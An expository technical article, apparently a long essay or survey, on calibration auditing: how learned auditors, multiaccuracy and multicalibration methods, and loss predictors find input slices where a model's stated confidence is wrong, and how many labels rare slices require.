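# Learned auditors that find where a model's confidence is wrong

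## What it means for confidence to be wrong on part of the inputs

A learned auditor is a model or search procedure that looks for inputs on which another model fails, without being given a list of places to look. One failure it can look for is misplaced confidence, where confidence is the probability a model gives, in words or as a score, that its answer is right. A classifier reading an X-ray might output 0.93 for "no fracture", and a language model can end an answer with "I am 80% sure". People and software act on these numbers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a diagnostic network that hands a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low. This works only if wrong answers tend to have low confidence, and it has to work for each kind of patient, because a good average doesn't help a patient whose kind of case is an exception.

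### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

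The basic measurement is the residual, which is the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence. At 80% confidence, a wrong answer has a residual of −0.8 and a right answer has a residual of +0.2. A negative average residual over many answers means the model is overconfident on them, and a positive average means it is underconfident.

To check a whole model, researchers usually sort its answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the one against the other. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

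$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. After exclusions, 87 problems remained, which is few enough to work through as an example.

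| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Weighting each gap by its number of problems gives an ECE of 0.513. The stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions to these open problems, but the model found 9. It was overconfident in every bin, so the average residual, about −0.51, has the same size as the ECE. The largest gap in the table, 0.90, rests on a single conjecture, which makes the worst bin a less reliable measure than the average.

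Developers seldom publish even the average calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Its "confidence" can mean the probability of the answer's tokens, or the percentage it states when asked how confident it is. Users normally see only the stated percentage.

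A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can disagree, and it is hard to say which is better. On medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports lower Brier scores (average squared residuals) for token probabilities than for stated confidence in every model. But Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers, stated confidence and correctness labels fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when they read its token probability. Across five open models and four datasets, the mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. This change reversed which signal had the lower ECE in 8 of 20 settings. An audit of one signal therefore doesn't carry over to the other, and a claim that a model is calibrated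 means little unless it specifies the signal and how the evaluators read it.

Models' stated confidence is mostly higher than their accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models, most of them now at least a generation old, averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Results for newer models are mixed. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the same tests. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports better Brier scores for the larger model within each generation, but its worst-calibrated model by a wide margin was a recent small one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

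### How opposing errors cancel

Overconfidence across the board is at least easy to see. Errors that point in different directions on different inputs are much harder to notice.

Suppose a language model gives 1,000 answers, each at 80% confidence. Half are about coding, and 450 of those 500 are right. The other half are about drug doses, and 350 of those 500 are right. All 1,000 answers fall into one bin, and 800 of them are right, so the bin's accuracy equals its confidence and the ECE is zero. But the average residual is +0.10 on coding and −0.10 on doses. A pharmacist who relies on the 80% figure would expect 100 of the 500 dose answers to be wrong, but 150 are.

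Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, in which a model guesses a person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within a set number of years. With a margin of one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they averaged 80.5% against 92.0%. Pooling the hard one-year questions with the easy twenty-year ones hides some of this error, because the underconfidence on the easy questions offsets part of the overconfidence on the hard ones.

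The usual fix for miscalibration is to rescale the confidence score. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw output scores by one fitted constant before converting them into probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, mapping old confidence to new. When applied to a single confidence number, both methods use only that number. In the example, every answer starts at 0.80, so every answer gets the same new value. Setting it to 0.70 corrects the confidence on dose questions but leaves coding answers underconfident by 20 points. The value that minimises squared error over all 1,000 answers is still 0.80. More data would not change this, because neither method uses the topic of the question.

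Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the quantity that rescaling leaves behind, which the literature calls grouping loss: the loss that comes from inputs with the same score but different true probabilities. Their illustration is a calibrated cancer-risk model. Of the people it scores at 0.6, 60% do have cancer, but one subgroup could be 100% cancer patients and another only 20%. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs that share a score. If every coding answer has a 0.9 chance of being right and every dose answer 0.7, the expected Brier score of 0.16 splits as follows:

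- calibration loss, the part that rescaling could remove: 0
- grouping loss: 0.01
- irreducible loss, from the chance that remains even with the true probabilities in hand: 0.15

A grouping loss as small as 0.01 corresponds to a 10-point error on every answer. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that dividing the inputs into regions yields only a lower bound on the grouping loss, since the true probabilities can still vary inside each region. For example, the dose answers might include adult doses that are mostly right and paediatric doses that are mostly wrong.

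Kelly and Smyth (2022) gave an early demonstration on real data in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They trained a neural network to predict cardiovascular disease, using a dataset of 70,000 patient records, and rescaled its scores with Platt scaling, a method closely related to temperature scaling. After rescaling, the ECE was 0.74% and the reliability diagram lay almost on the diagonal. But when they plotted the model's actual and predicted error against patient age, they found that it was underconfident by more than five percentage points for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones. To measure this, they defined variable-based calibration error (VECE), which uses the ECE formula but bins people by age, or another chosen variable, instead of by score. The model's VECE for age was 2.04%.

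In principle, the gap can be far larger than two percent. Kelly and Smyth prove that a two-class model can have an ECE of zero and a VECE of 25%, and that the possible gap approaches 50% as the number of classes grows. They also prove that the two measures are equal when a model is overconfident at every score and at every value of the variable, so a gap requires the model to be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

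Their census example, which I find hard to improve on as a warning about rescaling, would be clearer still with the steps in order.

The network predicts from 1994 census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Before any rescaling, it was overconfident at every age, with ECE and VECE both at 20.67%. Beta calibration, another method that uses only the score, reduced the ECE to 1.65%, but Kelly and Smyth found that the VECE by age was still 9.59%. The model was now overconfident for people aged 35 to 65 and underconfident for everyone else, an error that a reliability diagram could not show, though it would have shown the original overconfidence. When they let the correction depend on age as well, ECE was 1.64% and VECE 2.11%. Score-only rescaling doesn't always leave such an error. On a model that classifies Yelp reviews, beta calibration alone cut the VECE by review length from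 1.93% to 0.37%.

A more ambitious fix is to train a language model to predict its own accuracy, since the model can use the content of the question. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models this way on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains it tracked how concentrated their answers were, so a model that consistently picks the same wrong answer to a question about a dose would presumably still have high confidence.

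### Slices, prevalence and auditors

A slice is a subset of inputs that share some property, even if the property has no name. Its prevalence is its share of all inputs. The drug-dose slice above has a prevalence of 50%, and people aged 35 to 65 are also a large group. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from language models. On the birth dates of 5,000 people, the confidence of the small model Mistral-7B looked close to calibrated overall but was badly off for Indian and Chinese people.

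In these cases the researchers chose which variable to check, such as age or nationality. An auditor has to find the slice itself, using the inputs, the model's confidences and true answers. The source of those answers is called the oracle, and it can be a human expert, a reference answer or a judging model. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) define the target as the average residual at each point of the input space, rather than at each confidence level. They report that current open models are overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others.

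A slice's calibration error can also go undetected because the slice is rare, even when no errors cancel. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 questions concern paediatric doses, and the model is right on 4 of them at 80% confidence. If it is right on exactly 80% of the rest, overall accuracy is 79.6% and the ECE is 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of accuracy on a test of that size is about 1.3 points, so the 40-point error on the slice produces an overall gap too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

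### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

A confident error is a wrong answer with confidence above a chosen threshold. A single oracle check can confirm one, but one such error is not evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives 90% confidence. One example is the conjecture that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra rated at 90% and failed to solve.

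Finding a slice of inputs where confidence is systematically wrong takes many answers from that slice. The model solved two of the 42 conjectures rated between 50% and 59%, which shows systematic overconfidence, although Khaitan and colleagues caution that some problems had similar proof strategies and so were not fully independent.

Estimating how often a model fails in use requires knowing how the tested inputs relate to the inputs it will receive. The 10.3% success rate applies to conjectures the model had selected as promising, so it is not an estimate for open conjectures in general. Similarly, if a search for confident errors finds 30 in 100 attempts, the 30% measures how often the search succeeds, and the error rate on real users' questions could be one in a million.

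### When such a failure matters for safety

Wrong answers given with high confidence are less likely to be caught, because doctors double-check hesitant answers and automated pipelines stop or ask for help when confidence is low. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense name incorrect drug dosages as a frequent failure in medical question answering, one that non-expert users cannot easily detect. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that older models presented 88.4% of their most serious errors with high confidence. This is weak evidence of a hidden slice of inputs where confidence is unusually unreliable, because confidence in that study had almost no correlation with accuracy anywhere, and an ordinary check would reveal such a general failure.

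The remaining conditions are severe consequences and low prevalence. A rare failure does less total harm than a common one of equal severity, so it deserves a search only if each instance is very harmful, as an overdose is. But low prevalence also lets the failure survive testing. A common and harmful error will probably come to light without an auditor, through complaints if nothing else. The case for building auditors is therefore strongest for failures that combine high confidence, severe consequences and low prevalence.

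Several kinds of evidence bear on whether learned auditors find the inputs where a model's confidence is wrong. Theorists have proved that some auditors can bring a model to multiaccuracy (an average residual near zero on every slice that a given class of tests can pick out) or to multicalibration (calibration at each confidence level within every such slice). Other researchers plant a failure and count how often an auditor recovers it. In work on real data and in production, researchers don't know in advance which failures exist, but the errors weren't planted. Measurements of language models indicate how much local miscalibration there is to find. Generated tests, in which one model writes inputs to make another fail, reach failures absent from existing datasets but may include questions no user would send. Tail estimates are attempts to measure the rate of failures too rare for ordinary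 testing to encounter, and studies with people test whether anyone can use a slice once an auditor has reported it.

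## Proofs that an auditor can find and correct biased slices

An auditor could look for the drug-dose slice by checking the average residual on every candidate slice, but the number of slices grows too quickly with the number of attributes. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^d$ groups, as Kearns, Neel and colleagues note in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), so 30 attributes give about a billion. The auditors in this section instead fit a simple model to the residuals and treat any pattern it finds as a candidate slice. Theorists have proved that such an auditor can find and correct every sufficiently large error within a given class of slices. They have also proved how hard the search can be in the worst case.

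### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A test is a function $c$ that gives each input $x$ a number between −1 and 1. The simplest kind is 1 on a slice and 0 everywhere else. Let $f(x)$ be the model's confidence and $y$ the outcome (1 or 0). Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call a model multiaccurate for a class of tests $C$ if every test $c$ in $C$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x)\,(f(x)-y)\bigr] \le \alpha$$

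The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over all inputs, and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. The formula subtracts the outcome from the confidence, which reverses the sign of the residual, so a positive value on a slice means overconfidence. The class normally also contains the negative of each test, so the same inequality limits underconfidence too.

In the earlier example, dose questions made up half of the inputs and the model was overconfident on them by 10 points. The test gives 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so the model fails at a tolerance of 0.01. Only 10 in 1,000 questions were paediatric, so their gap of 40 points gives 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, and the model passes. The tolerance applies to the gap multiplied by the prevalence, so a slice that is a tenth as common needs ten times the gap to count as a violation. The definition doesn't measure how harmful an error is. A developer who already worries about paediatric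 doses can over-represent them in the audit data, which Kim and colleagues allow for, but this doesn't help with a slice nobody suspects.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea but set the tolerance differently. It averages over the slice alone, so $\alpha$ limits the gap itself, but its theorems cover only slices above a minimum prevalence $\gamma$. Like the other tolerance, this one leaves rare slices unprotected.

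Multiaccuracy has another weakness, because errors can cancel inside a slice just as they can cancel between slices. Suppose a model gives 200 answers about doses at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 70 | +0.10 |
| Both | 200 | 150 | 0 |

The average confidence in the dose slice is 75% and 75% of the answers are right, so the test for that slice gives zero. But a pharmacist who double-checks only the low-confidence answers will miss 20 errors among the answers given with 90% confidence, where the stated confidence implies 10.

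Multicalibration rules this out by requiring that, for each slice in the class and each confidence level $v$, the accuracy of the slice's answers at that level is within $\alpha$ of $v$. (The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each slice, because some confidence levels contain too few answers to check.) The model in the table does not meet this requirement at either level.

Both properties have to be limited to a class of slices with some structure, because one possible slice is the set of all inputs the model got wrong. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier fails on that set, and they compare requiring such a property on every possible slice to overfitting. One of Kim and colleagues' examples of a structured class is all slices that four features can define jointly, such as a combination of race, gender and two other attributes.

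Multiaccuracy can be surprisingly weak, even for a reasonable class. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and Kanade, 2025) finds it "rather weak" by itself, but much stronger when combined with ordinary calibration over all inputs. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) has an example that I will put in terms of coins.

Each input is a row of coin flips, the label is the last coin, and the tests depend only on the number of heads. A model that predicts with complete certainty that the label matches the first coin is right only half the time, but it passes every test exactly because swapping the first and last coins doesn't change the number of heads.

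In this example, $f$ is the probability of a label, so the errors from fully confident predictions of heads and tails cancel out. If $f$ is instead the confidence that the answer is right, the same model has $f = 1$ on every input and an accuracy of 50%, and the test that equals 1 everywhere gives 0.5. An auditor looking for misplaced confidence should therefore fit the right-or-wrong outcome, or at least treat the two predicted labels separately.

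### How Multiaccuracy Boost works

Kim and colleagues developed Multiaccuracy Boost, an algorithm that makes an existing model multiaccurate. It needs the model's predictions and some labelled data, but no access to the model's internals. They wrote it for a binary classifier, where $f$ is the probability of label 1, but the same steps work when $f$ is a confidence and $y$ records whether the answer was right.

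1. Split the inputs by the original model's prediction, into those above 1/2 and the rest. This gives three areas to search: all inputs, and each of the two parts.
2. Draw fresh labelled data. In each area, fit a function $h$ to the current errors $f(x) - y$, using a simple method such as ridge regression or a small decision tree.
3. Pick the area where the average of $h(x)(f(x) - y)$ is largest. If that average is at most $\alpha$, stop and return the current model.
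4. Otherwise multiply the odds of every prediction in that area by $e^{-\eta h(x)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and go back to step 2.

The split keeps false positives from offsetting false negatives, which can have different causes. It would expose the coin model at once, since that model is certain whenever it predicts heads but is right only half of those times. But it would miss the problem with the model in the table above, because 0.9 and 0.6 are both above 1/2. Step 2 uses fresh data because an auditor that reuses the same small sample in every round will eventually fit its noise.

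If $h = 1$ on the slice and the step is 0.5, one update multiplies the odds of each prediction there by $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$. A prediction of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, so the update lowers its odds to about 5.46 and the prediction to 0.845. Because the update acts on the odds, predictions always stay between 0 and 1, but extreme ones move slowly. Three such updates lower 0.90 to 0.67, whereas lowering 0.99 to 0.64 takes eight.

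The same update works on the coding and dose questions, which rescaling could not correct because every answer started with a confidence of 0.80. If $h$ is 1 on dose questions and −1 on coding questions, one step of 0.5 moves confidence to 0.71 on dose questions and 0.87 on coding questions, close to the true accuracies of 0.70 and 0.90.

### Why the loop ends and what it can damage

The proof that the loop ends follows the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to what actually happened). Kim and colleagues show that one update lowers this loss by at least

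$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x)(f(x)-y)\bigr] - \eta^2$$

The first term is the reduction in loss from moving in a direction that correlates with the errors, and the second is the most that overshooting can add to the loss. After an allowance for sampling error, the algorithm updates only when the true correlation is at least $\alpha/2$. With a step of $\alpha/4$, each update then lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/16$. The loss can't fall below zero, so the number of rounds is at most 16 times the starting loss divided by $\alpha^2$.

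In the coding and dose example, the model starts with a loss of about 0.50. At a tolerance of 0.05 the bound is about 3,200 rounds, and at 0.01 it is about 80,000. Real runs can be far shorter. The runs for which Kim and colleagues report a count stopped after 5, 7 and 50 rounds.

They also describe a faster variant that gives confident errors much more weight than less confident ones. Its auditor fits the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For a wrong answer, this derivative is $1/(1-f)$, which rises from 2.5 at a confidence of 0.6 to 100 at 0.99, whereas the plain error $f - y$ rises only from 0.6 to 0.99. The implementation smooths values above 10. If the auditor can learn the derivative well enough, the number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\alpha)$.

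A correction to one slice might make another slice worse. The do-no-harm theorem limits this for any slice that has a prevalence of at least $\gamma$ and that the auditor tests for, in both directions. If $\alpha \le \beta\gamma$, then

$$\text{error after} \le 3 \times \text{error before} + 4\beta$$

For a slice with a prevalence of 10% and an error rate of 2%, choosing $\beta = 0.01$ requires a tolerance of 0.001 and guarantees an error rate of at most 10% after correction. Kim and colleagues call this error bound very pessimistic and don't expect the error rate to increase in practice. For a slice with a prevalence of 1%, the same guarantee requires a tolerance of 0.0001, which raises the bound on the number of rounds a hundredfold.

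"Error" in this theorem means a prediction on the wrong side of 1/2, so the theorem's guarantee applies to a classifier's decisions and not its confidence. The stopping rule bounds the error in confidence, because when the loop ends, the average gap on such a slice is at most $\alpha/\gamma$, and so at most $\beta$.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that their method can turn any model into a multicalibrated one whose average squared error is at most $6\alpha$ higher. When the correction changes the predictions a lot, the squared error must fall by roughly the average squared change. Multicalibration therefore reduces accuracy very little, if at all, unlike some other fairness conditions.

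Their algorithm runs a similar loop over smaller cells, one for each slice at each confidence level. When a cell's average confidence is too far from its measured accuracy, the algorithm shifts the confidences in that cell by the difference. Each shift changes which inputs share a confidence level, so later checks depend on earlier results, and reusing the same data risks overfitting. To limit this, the algorithm submits its current estimate for a cell and receives the measured value only if the estimate is clearly off.

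According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), standard methods still test for violations and then repair them. Other methods feed the current prediction back into a learner as an extra input and minimise the prediction loss, without explicitly searching for violations. This can correct the confidences, but it doesn't identify a slice to inspect.

### Auditing is as hard as learning

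The guarantees depend on step 2, where the auditor must find a function that correlates with the model's errors whenever the model is biased on some slice in the class. Learning theorists call an algorithm that can do this a weak agnostic learner. "Agnostic" means that it assumes nothing about how the labels arise, and "weak" means that it doesn't have to find the best test. If some test in the class has a correlation above $\rho$ with the labels, the learner must return a function whose correlation with them is above some smaller number $\tau$, and that function may lie outside the class.

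Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated predictor and weak agnostic learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, for slices above the minimum prevalence. One half of the proof uses the learner as an auditor. To check the answers given at 90% confidence, the algorithm first corrects their average. It then labels each of these answers $(\text{confidence} - \text{outcome})/2$ and all other inputs 0. If the model is overconfident on a large enough slice at that level, the slice's test correlates with the labels, so the learner must return a function $h$. Subtracting a small multiple of $h$ from the confidences brings them closer to the true probabilities.

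The converse also holds. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and membership in some slice predicts them a little better than chance. A predictor that is multicalibrated on that slice must reflect this in its values, so the sign of its prediction also beats chance. A fast algorithm for multicalibration therefore gives a fast weak agnostic learner.

This makes the problem hard in the worst case, because agnostic learning is known to be hard. Under cryptographic assumptions, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the time needed for multicalibration grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of slices. Each added attribute can double the number of slices, so the time can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

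Kearns and colleagues independently reached a similar equivalence for audits that compare false-positive rates or rates of positive classification instead of calibration. The search is hard even for slices as simple as a conjunction of attributes. In their example, a classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so checking either attribute alone finds no disparity.

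The equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each data distribution separately, so if an ordinary method such as boosting or logistic regression can solve the learning problem on a particular dataset, it can also audit that dataset. Practitioners routinely learn accurate classifiers from classes that are hard to learn in the worst case, so auditing may also be feasible in practice.

Casacuberta and colleagues proved in November 2026 that multiaccuracy, though a weaker requirement than multicalibration, is no easier to achieve, up to polynomial factors. They show how to build an agnostic learner from any algorithm that produces multiaccurate predictors. A single such predictor may be useless, as the coin example shows, so their method calls the algorithm many times and averages the results. Each new predictor must be multiaccurate within every group of inputs that share a similar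 running average. Averaging keeps what the predictors have in common and cancels their arbitrary differences.

A guarantee therefore covers only the slices an auditor can express and learn. Kim and colleagues define passing an audit relative to a particular learning algorithm, so a model that passes an audit by ridge regression could fail one by decision trees. An auditor can't find a slice of paediatric doses if its inputs contain neither the patient's age nor anything correlated with it. If the errors follow a pattern too complicated for the auditor to learn, it will report nothing.

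Kim and colleagues assume nothing about how the original model arose, so their guarantee holds even if someone built the model to discriminate, but again only on slices the auditor can identify. Under cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant failures that no efficient auditor will find. Kim and colleagues are more optimistic about accidental failures, because simple auditors found the badly served groups in their experiments. Those experiments covered only a handful of datasets, and the theorems don't imply that simple auditors can find accidental failures in general.

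### Predicting another model's loss

Another way to audit a model is to train a second model to predict how badly the first will do on each input. *When Does a Predictor Know Its Own Loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is nearly the same task as auditing for multicalibration.

Their baseline is the loss that the first model's confidence implies. With squared loss, a predicted probability of $p$ implies an average loss of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 at 80% confidence. In the example with coding and dose questions, the actual average loss is 0.10 on coding and 0.22 on doses. A second model that predicts these two numbers has an advantage of $0.06^2 = 0.0036$ over the baseline, where advantage is the reduction in mean squared error.

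The link to calibration is a short identity. For squared loss,

$$(y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = (y-p)(1-2p)$$

The left side is the difference between the actual loss and the baseline. The right side is the ordinary residual multiplied by a factor that depends only on the confidence. Anything that predicts the left side better than a constant zero must therefore correlate with the residual multiplied by that factor.

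Gollakota and colleagues turn this into a guarantee in each direction. If a loss predictor has an advantage of $a$, its difference from the baseline, multiplied by $1-2p$, is a test on which the first model has a multicalibration error of at least $a/2$. They call such a test a witness. Conversely, if a test exposes an error of $b$ when multiplied by $1-2p$, it yields a loss predictor with an advantage of at least $b^2$. In the example, the test that is 1 on doses and −1 on coding gives $b = 0.06$. Adding 0.06 times this test to the baseline of 0.16 gives 0.22 for doses and 0.10 for coding, which are exactly the right losses.

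What a loss predictor can find depends on what it has access to, and Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| The loss predictor has access to | An advantage is a witness against |
|---|---|
| The first model's prediction only | Calibration |
| The prediction and the input | Multicalibration |
| The prediction, the input and a further representation of the input | Multicalibration with tests that can use that representation |

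A loss predictor given only the prediction has no advantage in the example, because every answer has a confidence of 0.80 and the average loss is 0.16, as the baseline implies. It must also be given the question to separate questions about doses from questions about coding.

The further representation can come from inside the first model, such as the output of its last layers. Using it saves computation, but a powerful enough loss predictor could compute the same representation from the input. A representation from outside the model can add information that can't be computed from the input. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere. The hospital may have the patient's history or a doctor's observations, so it might find slices that the model's developer could not have found with the original inputs.

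The result also bears on neural networks that produce both a prediction and an estimate of their own loss. If the loss estimate is clearly better than the baseline, the network has information about its errors that its prediction doesn't use, so the prediction could be improved. Ideally, a fully trained classifier's loss estimate would be little better than the baseline.

The factor $1-2p$ creates a blind spot at a prediction of 0.5, where the squared loss is 0.25 whatever the outcome and no loss predictor can improve on the baseline. A model that always predicts 50% could therefore be wrong about every group without a loss predictor detecting it. The signal is also weak near 0.5, so an error at 0.6 counts for a quarter as much as an equal error at 0.9. This matters less in a search for overconfidence, because the dangerous errors are in confident predictions. Gollakota and colleagues suggest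 using several loss functions with different blind spots.

Another option is to predict only whether the answer is wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the equivalence to this 0–1 loss, for models that may decline to answer. Such a model needs to rank its answers by how likely they are to be wrong, and the paper relates the gap between its ranking and a perfect one to how well its mistakes can be predicted. If $f$ is the confidence that the answer is right, the implied chance of error is $1-f$, and the difference between actual and implied error is $f-y$ at every confidence level, so no confidence level is a blind spot.

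Rare slices are harder to detect this way. On the paediatric questions, where the model is right 40% of the time at 80% confidence, the average squared loss is 0.40 instead of 0.16. But the slice is only 1% of the inputs, so even predicting this difference perfectly gives an advantage of just 0.0006. That is around 1% of the baseline's mean squared error of about 0.058, an improvement that is easy to overlook or mistake for noise.

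Gollakota and colleagues tested the correspondence on two tabular datasets, about credit default and bank marketing. They trained six kinds of model, including naive Bayes, random forests and neural networks, and then four kinds of loss predictor with access to the inputs. They measured multicalibration error as the worst calibration error among subgroups defined by features such as occupation, education and gender, with 13 subgroups in one dataset and 15 in the other. The loss predictors' advantage increased with the model's multicalibration error across the different kinds of model and loss predictor.

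They then compared subgroups within each model, using a neural network as the loss predictor. For the decision tree, support vector machine and naive Bayes models, which were poorly calibrated overall, the advantage was larger on the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible on every subgroup. This fits the theorem, but a negligible advantage can also mean that the loss predictor was too weak to find an error that was there. The subgroups were also fixed in advance, so the experiments don't test whether a loss predictor can help find a slice that nobody had named.

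## How many labels a rare slice requires

The guarantees described so far hold only if the auditor has enough labelled data. A rare slice can require millions of labels, even when its exact location is known.

### Counting examples

Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers belongs to a slice. A random sample of 100,000 labelled answers will contain about 10 from the slice. A sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and then no analysis of that sample can reveal a problem in the slice.

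Ten examples prove little even if the model gets all of them right. If its failure rate on the slice is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ examples is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. With 95% confidence, zero failures in $n$ examples therefore means only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For ten examples the exact bound is 26%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 examples without a failure, which would require labeling about 3 million random inputs if one in 10,000 belongs to the slice.

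The number of labels needed to detect overconfidence depends on how far the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. The table gives rough figures for a slice where the model's confidence is always 80%, using a test with an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| True accuracy on the slice | Labels needed from the slice | Random labels needed at 1 in 10,000 |
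|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 60% | 35 | 350,000 |
| 70% | 110 | 1.1 million |
| 75% | 420 | 4.2 million |

A 40-point gap, like the one on paediatric doses, can show up in ten labelled examples if the auditor chose the slice before seeing the labels.

Some recent audits do not test small groups. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, sort similar records into "pockets" and report any pocket with fewer than 100 audit records as untested. To test a pocket that contains 1 in 10,000 records, they would need a million audit records. Their method reserves 30% of the data for the audit, so the whole dataset would need more than 3 million. When they audited a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, only three pockets had enough data, and one of those held half of the stays. *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness audit for clinical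 risk models, also flags small groups without testing them, and warns that an estimate from too little data is not evidence that a disparity is absent.

### What the multiaccuracy bound requires

Kim and colleagues prove a bound that connects multiaccuracy to the error rate on a single slice. If the slice has prevalence $\gamma$ and the model is multiaccurate with tolerance $\alpha$, then

$$\text{error on the slice} \le \frac{2(\alpha+\tau)}{\gamma}$$

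"Error" again means a prediction on the wrong side of 1/2. The number $\tau$ is the average distance between the best available test and an ideal one, so a larger $\tau$ means a worse match to the slice. The ideal test is 0 outside the slice and +1 or −1 inside it, whichever makes the model's error count as positive.

In the proof, the ideal test would give a value of at least $\gamma$ times half the error rate, because the prediction and the outcome differ by at least 1/2 on every misclassified input. Multiaccuracy limits the real test's value to $\alpha$, and the ideal test's value can exceed it by at most $\tau$.

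With $\tau = 0$ and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% requires $\alpha \le 0.000005$. The match must be just as close, because a test that wrongly covers five inputs per million outside the slice uses up the whole allowance.

The general bound on labels allows for about $1/\alpha^2$ rounds of boosting, each with about $d/\alpha^2$ fresh labels, where $d$ measures the richness of the class of tests. (For a finite class, $d$ can be the logarithm of its size.) At this tolerance, $1/\alpha^2$ is 40 billion, so the total is on the order of $10^{21}$ labels even for $d = 1$.

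A real audit should need far fewer labels than this bound. Kim and colleagues call it "completely generic" and did not try to optimise it. Much of the excess comes from treating every test as if it could vary over all inputs. A test that is zero outside a slice of prevalence $\gamma$ has a variance of at most $\gamma$, so estimating its average to within $\alpha$ takes about $\gamma/\alpha^2$ labels. Here that is 4 million labels, about 400 of them from the slice, which is similar to the figures in the table. Real runs also tend to stop after a few rounds, and an auditor can reuse one batch of labels if it adds noise to limit overfitting.

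In one experiment, Kim and colleagues audited a gender classifier with only 855 face images, and its error rate on dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%. But dark-skinned women made up 21% of that dataset, so the audit had roughly 180 images of them. Its success is weak evidence that 855 images would be enough for a slice a thousand times rarer.

### Why multicalibration takes more labels than calibration

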